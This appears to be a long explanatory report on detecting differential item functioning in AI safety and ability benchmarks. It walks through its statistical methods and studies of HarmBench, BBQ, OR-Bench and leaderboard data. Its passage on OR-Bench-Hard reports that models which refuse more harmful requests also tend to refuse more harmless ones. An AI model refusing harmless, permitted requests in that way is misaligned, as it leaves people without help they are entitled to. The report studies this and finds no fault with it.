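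Wide bands match models only roughly. Suppose an item has a = 1.2 and b = 0 in both families, and the low band contains models with trait values of −1 and 0. Their chances of passing are 23% and 50%. If most of family A's models in this band are at 0 and most of family B's are at −1, the item will appear to favour family A even though it has no DIF. Narrower bands reduce this problem but leave fewer models in each. Stewart and colleagues used three bands.

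The Mantel-Haenszel method also does not work well for non-uniform DIF. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) points out that the method was not designed to detect it. Suppose family A passes 2 of 10 in the low band and 8 of 10 in the high band, while family B passes 4 of 10 and 6 of 10. The two gaps cancel, so the common odds ratio is 1, even though the item works differently in the two families at both levels.

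### Logistic regression

Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF and does not require bands. It predicts the log-odds of passing, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. For each item, the analyst fits three models in turn:

1. log-odds = β0 + β1 × score
2. log-odds = β0 + β1 × score + β2 × family
3. log-odds = β0 + β1 × score + β2 × family + β3 × score × family

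The score is the total score or an estimate of the latent trait, and the family variable is 0 for family A and 1 for family B. If adding β2 improves the fit significantly, the item result depends on family even among models with the same score, which indicates uniform DIF. If adding β3 improves the fit further, the size of the family effect changes with the score, which indicates non-uniform DIF. The analyst judges each improvement with a likelihood-ratio test, as in the comparison of factor models.

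Briggs applies this to the mathematics item with the largest DIF in his data, which 28% of male and 16% of female students answered correctly. Adding the student's sex reduced the misfit by 18.5 points, more than the 3.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. Letting the effect of sex vary with the score reduced the misfit by only another 0.002 points. So the item was harder for female students than for male students with the same score, and the gap in log-odds was about the same at every score.

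These regressions are closely related to the two-parameter IRT model, in which the log-odds of passing are a(θ − b). For the item with uniform DIF in the table of curves, the log-odds differ between the groups by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 at every level of the trait. This corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.6, or 2.3 delta units. If the item's discrimination differs between the groups, the gap in log-odds changes with the trait, and β3 measures that change.

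Ordinary logistic regression also has trouble with small groups, because it has no finite estimate for the family effect if every model in one family passes the item. Stewart and colleagues checked their Mantel-Haenszel results with a version that avoids this problem by adding a penalty that pulls the estimates towards zero.

### Putting two calibrations on one scale

A third approach compares the item's curve in one family directly with its curve in the other. Calibrating the items separately on each family's answers gives difficulties and discriminations to compare, but the two sets of difficulties may have different zero points. A latent trait has no natural zero, so calibration software typically sets each group's average trait to 0. If family B is less inclined to refuse, its lower average also becomes 0, and every item appears harder for it.

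In the next table, family B's average trait is 0.5 lower than family A's. Items 1 to 3 work the same way in both families, but item 4 is 0.8 harder for family B.

| Item | Difficulty, calibrated on A | Difficulty, calibrated on B | Difference | Difference minus 0.5 | Difference minus 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
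| 4 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The analyst links the two calibrations by choosing anchor items, which are assumed to work alike in both families. If items 1 to 3 are the anchors, their average difference is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from every difference removes the impact and leaves the true DIF of 0.8 on item 4. Zumbo criticises several analysts who tested the raw differences because they mistakenly believed the Rasch model made this step unnecessary.

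In the two-parameter model, the unit of the trait may also differ between the calibrations, because the software typically sets each group's standard deviation to 1. The analyst then needs a multiplier as well as a shift. The Stocking-Lord method chooses both so that, at every level of the trait, the anchor items give nearly the same expected total score in both calibrations.

Once both sets of estimates are on one scale, a Wald test divides the remaining difference in difficulty by its standard error. If item 4's difficulty has a standard error of 0.2 in each family, the difference has a standard error of about 0.28, and the test statistic is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.8. A statistic above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

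Multiple-group IRT links the two families' scales and tests the item in one analysis. The analyst fits the model to both families at once, holding the anchor items' parameters equal and letting the average and spread of the trait differ between families. The analyst does this twice, first with the suspect item's parameters held equal across families and then with them free to differ. The second fit has two more free parameters, one difficulty and one discrimination, so the item has significant DIF at the 5% level if the misfit falls by more than about 6.0 points.

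This comparison uses the trait directly rather than a total score as a proxy, but it requires estimating parameters for each family. Stewart and colleagues decided against it because they had only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. They cautioned that small groups also cause problems for the simpler tests.

### Anchors and the problem of circularity

An analyst needs anchor items to detect DIF, but choosing them safely requires knowing which items have DIF. The last column of the table of difficulties shows the result of using all four items as anchors. The average difference is then 0.7, so the DIF on item 4 looks smaller than it is, and the other three items seem to favour family B even though they work the same way for both families.

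Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression have the same problem when they match on a total score that includes suspect items. Suppose a test has seven sound items and three that are unfairly hard for family B. A model from family A scores 7 out of 10 by passing five sound items and two unfair ones, and a model from family B scores 7 by passing six and one. Matching on the total pairs them as equals, though B's model did better on the sound items. Across many such pairs, the sound items will seem to favour family B.

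One remedy is purification, in which the analyst runs the test once with the full score, removes the flagged items from the score and runs it again. ETS does this in two steps, according to Zieky. NCES's *NAEP Specifications in DIF Procedures* (2008) describes the same procedure for the US national assessment of school students, except that when analysts test a removed item, they add it back to the matching score for that test only.

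The Rasch model gives a reason for doing this, even though it seems to bring the circularity back. In that model, the total score contains all the information the answers give about the trait. Two test-takers with the same total therefore have the same chance of having passed an item, whichever group they come from, as long as the total includes that item. If the total leaves the item out, test-takers from the stronger group will on average have a slightly higher trait level at the same score, and the item may seem to favour them.

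Some procedures repeat the cycle until the set of flagged items stops changing. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) instead used a fixed number of rounds, three, for language models. After each round, they kept the items that differed least between model families and used them to measure ability in the next round.

Zwick found that purification improves detection when most of the DIF favours one group, but can make it worse when the DIF is split about evenly between the groups. In the balanced case, the errors in the full score largely cancel, and removing items makes the score less precise. She still recommends purification when nothing is known about the likely pattern. A quirk that a developer trains into its whole model family could well push many items in one direction, which is when purification helps most.

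Anchors for IRT can also be selected in many ways. *Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) describes a common method that tests each item against all the others and keeps the four with the least sign of DIF. This method produces many false alarms when DIF is unbalanced, because the imbalance distorts the initial comparison.

Their own method does not need a list of anchors. It shifts one set of difficulties relative to the other until the differences between them are most unequal, with most items matching closely and a few standing out. It measures this inequality with the Gini index, which economists use for incomes. For the four items in the example, a shift of 0.5 gives an index of 0.75, the highest possible for four items, while a shift of 0.7 gives 0.25. The method therefore finds the right shift, provided that DIF is concentrated in a few items.

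Such an assumption is unavoidable. Strobl and colleagues note that, outside simulations, an analyst cannot check whether the anchors were well chosen. Like the factor models, all the methods described here would treat a shift shared by every item as impact. For a safety benchmark, an evaluator could at least choose anchors without relying on the response matrix. For example, direct requests that human reviewers have scored in both families are better candidates than prompts whose outcome may depend on memorised text or a stock disclaimer.

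### Testing hundreds of items

If an analyst tests each of the roughly 400 usable items in a benchmark such as HarmBench at the 5% level, about 20 will be flagged by chance even if none has DIF. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* notes that when only about 5% of the items on school tests are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be false. Stricter thresholds would remove some false flags but would also miss more real DIF.

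The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 398 items, each p-value must be below about 0.00013, which raises the required chi-square from 3.8 to about 14.7. The item in the worked example would need about 210 models, with the same pass rates, to reach this. A pool of 80 models could therefore contain items with an odds ratio of 3.6 that the corrected test would usually miss.

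Stewart and colleagues instead used simulation to set the threshold. They generated 5,000 artificial response matrices from their fitted IRT model, with no DIF and with the real group labels attached. They recorded the largest test statistic of any item in each matrix and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these maxima. This threshold accounts for the actual group sizes and keeps the chance of wrongly flagging even one item to 5%, but only if the fitted model describes the data well.

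An evaluator can also reduce the number of tests by predicting where DIF will appear. Zumbo describes a proposal by Louis Roussos and William Stout to form hypotheses about secondary abilities first and then test bundles of related items. For instance, if one family has memorised more copyrighted text, an evaluator could predict DIF on the copyright prompts and test them as a group. If the test confirms the prediction, the evaluator also has an explanation for the DIF, which a list of flagged items would not provide.

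### When a second trait looks like DIF

Meredith's explanation of why invariance fails, an unmodelled second trait on which the groups differ, also applies to a single item. Suppose the log-odds of passing a copyright prompt are:

log-odds = refusal trait − memorisation

Suppose every model in family A has a memorisation level 1 unit higher than every model in family B. Two models from different families with the same refusal trait then differ by 1 in log-odds, an odds ratio of about 2.7 in favour of family B. An analyst who models only refusal will find DIF of about 2.35 delta units. Matching the models on memorisation as well would remove the DIF.

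A difference in memorisation between two model families would not cause DIF on items that do not depend on memorisation. Copyright prompts would also show no DIF if both families had memorised the same works to the same extent.

Zieky gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. The total score mostly reflects algebra, so it matches people poorly on geometry, and fair geometry questions may show DIF. If most questions were on geometry, the algebra questions might be flagged instead. Which items look unusual therefore depends partly on the mix of questions in the test.

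Clusters of flagged items can reveal such a second trait. The method of Strobl and colleagues shifts one group's item difficulties relative to the other's and computes the Gini index at each shift. The index may have more than one peak, with the difficulties of a different set of items aligning across the two groups at each. An evaluator can also match models separately within each kind of prompt and see whether the flags disappear.

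### What a flag can and cannot establish

An item flagged for DIF may still be fair, depending on what the test is supposed to measure. On a licensing test for nurses, women might find a question about breast cancer easier than men with the same total score do. Zieky considers the question fair if all nurses ought to know the answer, but notes that it might be unfair in a test of general knowledge for people without that training.

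The same question applies to the copyright prompts. A publisher choosing a model may care whether it recites protected books, whatever the reason, and would want to keep those prompts even if they show DIF. A buyer who wants to know how firmly a model refuses dangerous requests would have good reason to score the copyright prompts separately.

The statistics also do not identify what caused a difference. Zumbo points out that nearly all DIF studies are observational, so they cannot show that group membership itself produced the difference. Zheng and Yang similarly treat a large model-family effect as a difference that remains after they adjust for ability, rather than as evidence of unfairness or of anything specific that the developer did.

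ETS therefore combines the statistics with human judgement. Its test developers avoid class C items unless the test needs them, and anyone who includes one must document the reason and have a second reviewer confirm it. If an item is flagged only after people have taken the test, reviewers who did not work on the test examine it before ETS releases scores, and remove it from the scoring if they judge that it may be unfair. But the ETS researcher William Angoff, quoted by Zumbo, reported in 1993 that test developers were often baffled by large DIF values on apparently reasonable items.

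DIF on individual items may have little effect on the total score. If ten items out of 400 each have a pass rate 20 percentage points lower for one family than for comparable models from another, the family's score falls by half a percentage point. If five of the ten favour each family by the same amount, the effects cancel and the score does not change. A shift of half a point could reverse the order of two nearly tied models, but would hardly matter to a buyer comparing scores of 60% and 80%.

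## Do safety benchmarks measure the same thing in different developers' models?

Researchers appear to have tested this directly on only one benchmark, HarmBench, and for only one pair of developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stewart and colleagues found 13 prompts that the two companies' models passed at different rates even when the models had the same estimated tendency to refuse. When they matched models on this tendency separately for each type of prompt, only one such difference remained. Larger studies cover more benchmarks and models but analyse all developers together.

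### HarmBench measures more than one trait

Four of HELM Safety's five prompt collections could plausibly measure a single trait, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three of those four are saturated, so Stewart and colleagues analysed only the fourth, HarmBench. Of its 398 usable items, 199 are direct requests, 99 place the request in a longer scenario and 100 ask for copyrighted text.

If one trait determines which items a language model passes, a statistical model with one trait should predict the answers about as well as one with several traits. To check this, the researchers hid a random fifth of the cells in the response matrix, fitted each statistical model to the other cells and predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this five times, hiding different cells each time.

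They measured error by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the statistical model gave to the actual outcome. Perfect predictions would give 0. Predicting the average pass rate of 67% for every cell would give about 0.63.

| Traits in the statistical model | Item curves | Log-loss on hidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| One | One-parameter (Rasch) | 0.330 |
| One | Two-parameter | 0.470 |
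| One | Three-parameter | 0.322 |
| Two to ten, found by the software | Two-parameter | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three, one for each type of prompt | Two-parameter | 0.258 |
| Seven, one for each subject, such as cybercrime | Two-parameter | 0.255 |

The best one-trait model typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 72%. The three-trait model, which has one trait per type of prompt, gave it about 77% and predicted better in each of the five rounds. It also predicted better than the models in which the software looked for traits on its own, probably because it has far fewer quantities to estimate. Models with three and seven traits predicted almost equally well, and the researchers preferred three because it is simpler.

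The value of 0.470 looks like a software failure. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, which should therefore fit the visible answers at least as well. Judging by the reported fit statistics, it fitted them much worse. But the case for several traits does not depend on this value, because the same comparison using only Rasch curves gives 0.330 for one trait and 0.263 for three.

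Most of the improvement seems to come from the copyright prompts. The traits for direct requests and scenarios correlate at 0.79, but the copyright trait correlates with them at only 0.45 and 0.60, which is consistent with the explanation that copyright prompts depend largely on memorised text. Without those prompts, separating direct requests from scenarios lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. This smaller improvement was consistent across five new rounds, so the two types are not fully interchangeable. Still, a score that excluded the copyright prompts would come much closer to measuring one trait than the published HarmBench score does.

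### Differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

The two companies' models do about equally well on HarmBench overall, with average pass rates of 0.866 for 21 OpenAI models and 0.889 for 11 Anthropic models. Stewart and colleagues tested for DIF twice, matching models first on one estimate of ability for the whole benchmark and then on a separate estimate for each type of prompt. A flag in the table means the item exceeded a strict threshold, which limits the chance of even one false flag in the whole set to 5%.

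| Items tested, and matched on | Items | Flags, Mantel-Haenszel | Flags, logistic regression | Items above their own 5% threshold, Mantel-Haenszel | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | 398 | 13 | 17 | 94 | 20 |
| Direct requests | 199 | 0 | 2 | 27 | 10 |
| Scenarios | 99 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 5 |
| Copyright | 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

Matching within each type of prompt reduced the flags from 13 to 1 under one method and from 17 to 2 under the other. Matching models within each of the seven subjects gave similar results. The main exception was cybercrime, where Mantel-Haenszel still flagged two of 67 items and logistic regression flagged four.

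The last two columns, however, show that with matching by type of prompt, 50 items still exceeded their own threshold, when chance alone would produce about 20. This excess is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that differ on one item tend to differ on similar items too, so the count can rise well above 20 by luck. Still, the one flagged item may not be the only one that differs, since many differences between the companies could be too small to pass the strict threshold.

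The lack of flags in the earlier comparison of closed and openly available models is weak evidence about individual developers. Each group mixes models from many companies, so a quirk in one company's models would affect only part of its group and could easily go unnoticed.

### Why most of the flags disappeared

One explanation is that the flags came from combining different behaviours into one score. Models from the hypothetical families A and B both scored 80%, so matching on the total score treats them as equals. The copyright prompts then appear to favour B, and the dangerous requests appear to favour A, even if every prompt works as it should. Matching separately on each type of prompt removes these flags because it compares models that scored equally on that type.

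Another explanation is that the narrower matching hides real differences between the developers. Stewart and colleagues note that they estimated each model's ability on the scenario prompts from its answers to those same prompts. A bias that affected every scenario equally would therefore lower the estimated ability of one company's models without making any single scenario stand out, so the flags would disappear even though the scores still favoured the other company.

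If the first explanation is right, publishing three scores instead of one solves most of the problem of comparing the companies. If the second is right, the three scores could be biased too. We can't tell from the response matrix which is right, and both may be partly true. Either way, the total score is a poor basis for saying which company's models refuse more firmly.

If the researchers took their overall ability estimates from the failed two-parameter fit, some of the 13 flags could reflect poor matching on ability. Repeating the test with abilities from the Rasch or three-parameter model would check this with little extra work.

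Stewart and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. Their 81 models happened to be on a leaderboard, and models from the same company are not independent, which may have inflated the number of flags. They used two language models as judges and did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring method. They also counted every answer short of a perfect grade as a failure, and a more lenient rule might give a different pattern. The newest models date from November 2025, so the results may not hold for models sold now.

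### Do different benchmarks measure the same trait?

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study done with the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined how benchmarks relate to one another. The researchers ran 192 language models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. For each benchmark, they used a two-parameter IRT model to estimate every language model's ability. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 language models with complete scores, looking for a small number of traits that could explain the correlations between these abilities.

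One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers settled on three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Large language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
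| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

The evidence for the third factor is weaker than for the first two. One common test for the number of factors supports three, but a variant of it supports two, and the researchers say they cannot clearly decide between them. The three groups of benchmarks also match three ways of scoring, as the last column of the table shows. Like HarmBench, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer consist of harmful requests, but neither belongs to the same factor as HarmBench. Some of the separation may therefore come from the scoring rules rather than the models' behaviour.

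OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look dangerous, and a model passes by answering them. Ability on it correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. Differences in scoring rules cannot so easily explain this result, because language models judge the answers to all three benchmarks. If an evaluator averages such benchmarks, the two effects partly cancel, and the result depends on how much weight each benchmark gets.

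That correlation describes the whole pool, so it need not hold within any one developer's models. Suppose every model from a strict developer refuses about 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while every model from a lenient developer refuses 70% and answers 90%. The two abilities would have a strong negative correlation across the pool, even though they might have none within each developer's models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not fit the factors separately for each developer, so their study does not establish even configural invariance, which requires that the same items measure the same traits in every group.

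Their approach also treats each benchmark as a single trait, so it could not have found the split between types of prompt in HarmBench.

One study found mainly a single safety trait rather than several. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models from five families on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests translated into ten languages. They required the strongest factor to account for 3 times as much variation as the next before treating safety as one trait. The ratio was 7.4 on MultiJail. On a second benchmark, XSafety, it was 3.3, just above the threshold. They conclude that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism.

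This result conflicts less with the others than it seems to, because MultiJail tests whether models refuse dangerous or abusive requests and does not reward them for answering harmless ones. Stewart and colleagues likewise found that, excluding copyright, most subjects in HarmBench correlate strongly, often between 0.65 and 0.85. Refusing dangerous requests may well be close to a single trait, while a score that also covers copyright, harmless requests and truthfulness measures more than one.

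### How families reach similar scores in different ways

Benchmarks for social bias give a clearer example of developers reaching similar results by different means. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, compared 30 models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families on more than a million prompts. One of their benchmarks was BBQ, the set of multiple-choice questions on social bias that HELM Safety also uses. For its ambiguous questions, where the story gives no grounds for choosing between two people and "unknown" is correct, the benchmark calculates a bias score:

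bias score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1)

The share covers only answers in which the model picks one of the two people. A positive score means the model leans towards stereotypes, a negative score means it leans against them, and zero counts as neutral.

A model's score can therefore approach zero either because it chooses more evenly between the two people or because it rarely chooses either. A model that answers "unknown" to 95% of the questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 90% of the rest scores 100 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 4. A model that answers "unknown" to only 20% and gives the stereotyped answer to 52.5% of the rest also scores 100 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 4, although it is much less biased when it chooses a person.

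Jeong and colleagues found a similar pattern in real model families when they compared base models with versions that developers had trained to follow instructions. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, this training replaced more than half of the biased answers with "unknown", and the average bias score fell from 4.4 to 0.2. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it replaced only about 40%, but the score still fell from 18.6 to 1.4 because the remaining answers also became more balanced. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B answered "unknown" much more often after training, but its score rose from 12.0 to 15.7 because it had mostly stopped giving answers that went against the stereotype, so stereotyped answers made up a larger share of the rest.

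The researchers also used UnQover, a benchmark that makes models choose between two people without an "unknown" option. Stereotyped preferences reappeared in models that had looked neutral on BBQ, especially small ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini often abstained on BBQ but favoured women on UnQover's gender questions. A low bias score can therefore accurately reflect how a model behaves when it may abstain but be a poor guide to how it behaves when it must choose.

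The study did not match models on a latent trait, so it does not test for DIF. Jeong and colleagues also describe their comparisons between companies as observational, since the companies' models differ in many ways at once. But their results point to habitual abstention as a likely source of DIF. BBQ also has questions in which the story makes the answer clear, so "unknown" is wrong. A family that habitually abstains would score higher on the ambiguous questions, and lower on the clear ones, than an equally unbiased family that does not.

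Prompt language can also affect families differently. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, xAI's Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while OpenAI's GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The pattern was not stable, since eight GPT configurations also did worst in English on XSafety. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Alibaba's Qwen models scored 20 to 45 percentage points higher on English sets of scenarios than on Norwegian ones, while Gemma models scored 10 to 22 points higher on the Norwegian sets. The sets also differed in subject, so language may not be the only cause. Even so, the gap between Qwen and Gemma on a mixed benchmark would depend on how many Norwegian scenarios it included.

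### Short tests and unstable items

IRT is attractive for safety testing because it lets an evaluator use a few informative items in place of a whole benchmark. An item's information at a given trait level is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is its discrimination and P is the chance that a model at that level passes it. An item with a discrimination of 2 provides 1.0 unit of information for a model with a 50% chance of passing it, but only 0.19 for a model with a 95% chance. An adaptive test estimates the model's trait level after every answer and picks the item with the most information at that level.

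Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, checked on six benchmarks whether a short test ranks language models in the same order as the full benchmark. They set aside ten models at random, calibrated the items on the others and compared the two rankings of the ten. They repeated this with 70 to 100 random splits. The table gives the average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings.

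| Benchmark | Items in the short test | Items in the full benchmark | Adaptive test | Same number of random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 | 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 | 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 17 | 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

On HarmBench, random items did as well as the adaptive test. On the sixth benchmark, SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 560 of the 11,435 items, while the adaptive test had not reached it with about 3,000. On the other benchmarks, the adaptive test greatly reduced the number of items needed. For example, six items from AIR-Bench were enough to put ten models in nearly the right order.

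The study also shows that a saturated benchmark can still help rank models. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models passed more than 95% of the items, but a model that passes 95.7% of 1,000 items has failed 43, while one that passes 99.9% has failed only one. Saturation is a bigger problem when testing for DIF, because most items have too few failures to compare.

High correlations such as these show that the short test agrees with the full benchmark, but not that the benchmark itself is fair to every family. If the full benchmark scores one developer's models five points too low, an accurate short test will reproduce the error. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who built their own short tests, write that reproducing a benchmark with fewer items does not show that it predicts safety in use, or that the same items will stay informative for future models.

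Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the language models used for calibration. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured part of this dependence. They randomly split their pool of models in half and calibrated the items separately on each half. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked their discrimination in the other.

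| Benchmark | Discrimination retained, ordinary calibration | Discrimination retained, with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

In a small pool of models, an item can separate the strong models from the weak ones perfectly by chance, which makes its estimated discrimination very high. The estimate then drops in the other half of the pool. Regularisation reduces this problem by adding a prior distribution that pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values. Even with regularisation, the items that seemed best lost between a quarter and a third of their discrimination on average, although both halves came from the same pool and contained models from many of the same developers. Discrimination might fall further in models from an unfamiliar family, but this experiment cannot show by how much.

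### Why random splits do not test transfer between families

All of these studies checked their results on data that they kept out of the calibration, but none held out a whole model family, so none tested transfer to a new family. Stewart and colleagues held out individual answers, so every language model still contributed about 80% of its answers to the fit. Spagliardi and colleagues held out whole models, as did Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who calibrated their short tests on a random 75% of the models and checked them on the rest.

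The difference matters because a random split almost always puts models from the same developer in both the calibration set and the test set. The pool of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues contains 36 Qwen models and 17 from OpenAI. If each model has a one-in-four chance of landing in the test set, all 17 OpenAI models will land there together less than once in a billion splits. Even xAI's three models would all land there in only about one split in 64. A "new" model in such a test is typically a close relative of several models that were used to calibrate the items.

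Some of these relatives are nearly identical. Anthropic's 11 entries in the HarmBench analysis include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended reasoning. Models from different developers can also be related. The pool of 192 models includes a DeepSeek model and several Nous Research models that are all built on Llama, so removing only Meta's models would leave these relatives of Llama in the calibration.

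A random split can miss a family effect. Suppose that models from families A and B all have the same level of the latent trait, but A's models pass an item 90% of the time and B's pass it 50% of the time. An evaluator who calibrates on equal numbers from both will estimate a pass rate of 70%. This estimate will be off by 20 percentage points for held-out models from either family, and the evaluator will report an error of about that size. For a third family with the same trait level, the error would be 60 points if its models pass the item 10% of the time, and zero if they pass it 70% of the time. The evaluator can't tell from the random split which will happen, because the split includes only families already in the pool.

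Random splits are useful for some purposes. If a short test has been validated on held-out Qwen models, a company has some reason to trust its score for the next small Qwen update, but a regulator can't rely on that validation when assessing the first model from a new developer.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), a study of ability benchmarks, held out one model family at a time. On most of its data, it predicted the held-out family's scores less accurately than those of models held out in ordinary cross-validation. It notes that its result for one benchmark understates the loss of accuracy, because models derived from the held-out family stayed in the calibration data when they could not be identified by name.

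### The missing test

As of October 2026, no published study appears to calibrate a benchmark of harmful requests on some model families and then check it on a family left out entirely. Nor does any appear to run a full multi-group invariance test of a safety benchmark across developers. Such work may exist outside the better-known studies, since researchers release work on language models quickly and under many different names. Ability benchmarks have been tested on left-out families. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), for instance, left out the Qwen, Google, IBM, Meta and 01.AI models in turn.

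In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, a study of ability benchmarks, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) held out individual models rather than whole families. They tried adaptive tests on summarisation, translation and three other tasks, using 21 models from six families. They ran each model at four temperatures, a setting that controls how random its answers are. In each round they excluded all four temperature versions of four randomly chosen models from the calibration. A model's own answers therefore didn't help calibrate the items used to test it, but answers from other models in its family could.

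Zhang and colleagues came closest to a full multi-group test, but their groups were languages, not developers. They fitted one IRT model to all ten languages, used 40 prompts that behaved alike across languages as anchors, and estimated how much harder each of the other prompts became in each language. The same statistical model could in principle compare developers, but the comparison would depend much more on the anchors. Every language model in the study answered in all ten languages, so its own answers help to put the languages on one scale. No model belongs to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so only the prompts can connect the two companies' scales.

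## What have the same checks found outside safety testing?

Researchers have checked general-ability benchmarks, which test skills such as reasoning and factual knowledge, far more thoroughly than safety benchmarks. Public leaderboards have recorded which questions thousands of openly available models got right, so analysts can compare much larger groups than the 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models in the HarmBench audit. The largest study found that differences between families barely change the overall ranking but often decide which of two nearly tied models comes first.

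### Rescoring five benchmarks

Zheng and Yang used answers from 1,823 to 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro contain exam questions in many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) contains reasoning tasks. In HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and in WinoGrande it fills a gap in a sentence with one of two words.

They sorted the models into five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) by searching the models' names for these words. Each family includes the original developer's models and the many versions that other people have trained further and uploaded. A model's "owner" is the account that uploaded it.

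The researchers wanted to know whether two models would keep their order if the benchmark contained only the questions on which the families differ least. They began by splitting the owners into two halves, and used the first half to fit this model to every question:

log-odds of a correct answer = ability term + easiness of the question + family effect

The ability term has multiple dimensions because models can be good at some kinds of question and bad at others. The number of dimensions ranges from 8 to 128, depending on the benchmark. The researchers chose it by how well it predicted answers left out of the fit, without using the family labels.

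The family effect is the difference between families that the rest of the formula doesn't explain. Suppose that for one question it is 0.5 for Qwen, −0.5 for Phi and somewhere in between for the others. If the rest of the formula gives a 50% chance of a correct answer, the family effect raises that to 62% for a Qwen model and lowers it to 38% for a Phi model. The question's DIF is measured by the gap between the highest and lowest effects, which here is 1.0.

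For each combination of topic and difficulty, Zheng and Yang then kept the half of the questions with the least DIF. They weighted the remaining questions to preserve the original balance, so if they kept five of ten easy history questions, each of the five counted double. They used this shorter test to score models from the other half of the owners, then repeated the procedure with the halves swapped. This way, no model was scored on questions selected using results from its own owner's models.

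In a hypothetical example, one model answers 704 of 1,000 questions correctly and a model from another family answers 700. On the 500 questions with the most DIF, the first model gets 360 right and the second gets 345. Removing those questions puts the second model ahead, with 355 of the remaining 500 right (71.0%) to the first model's 344 (68.8%).

The rankings changed little overall. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models, was between 0.900 and 0.948. Without ties, a tau of 0.900 means 95% of pairs kept their order. But many pairs with nearly equal scores switched order. The table covers pairs of models that came from different families and owners and originally scored within one percentage point of each other.

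| Benchmark | Questions | Near-tied pairs | Reversed by the low-DIF half | Reversed by a typical random half | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BBH | 5,761 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

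If the original order were unrelated to the order on the low-DIF questions, about half of the pairs would reverse. The share that reverses on MMLU-Pro is close to half, so a lead of less than one point on it is weak evidence of which model would lead on questions that work alike across families.

The problem extends beyond gaps of one point. The low-DIF half of MMLU-Pro reversed 23.6% of pairs within five points of each other, compared with 4.5% for random halves. On HellaSwag the figures were 7.4% and 2.2%. These pairs include near ties, which reverse most often, so the rate for pairs a full five points apart must be lower.

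### Random halves and pairs from the same family

Halving the number of questions makes any test less precise, and near ties are the most likely comparisons to reverse as a result. Zheng and Yang therefore drew 1,000 random halves of each benchmark, with the same number of questions from every combination of topic and difficulty, and counted the reversals. WinoGrande's low-DIF half reversed more near ties than HellaSwag's did, but random halves of WinoGrande reversed just as many, so the higher count isn't evidence of a bigger problem comparing model families. On the other four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random halves reversed as many pairs as the low-DIF half did.

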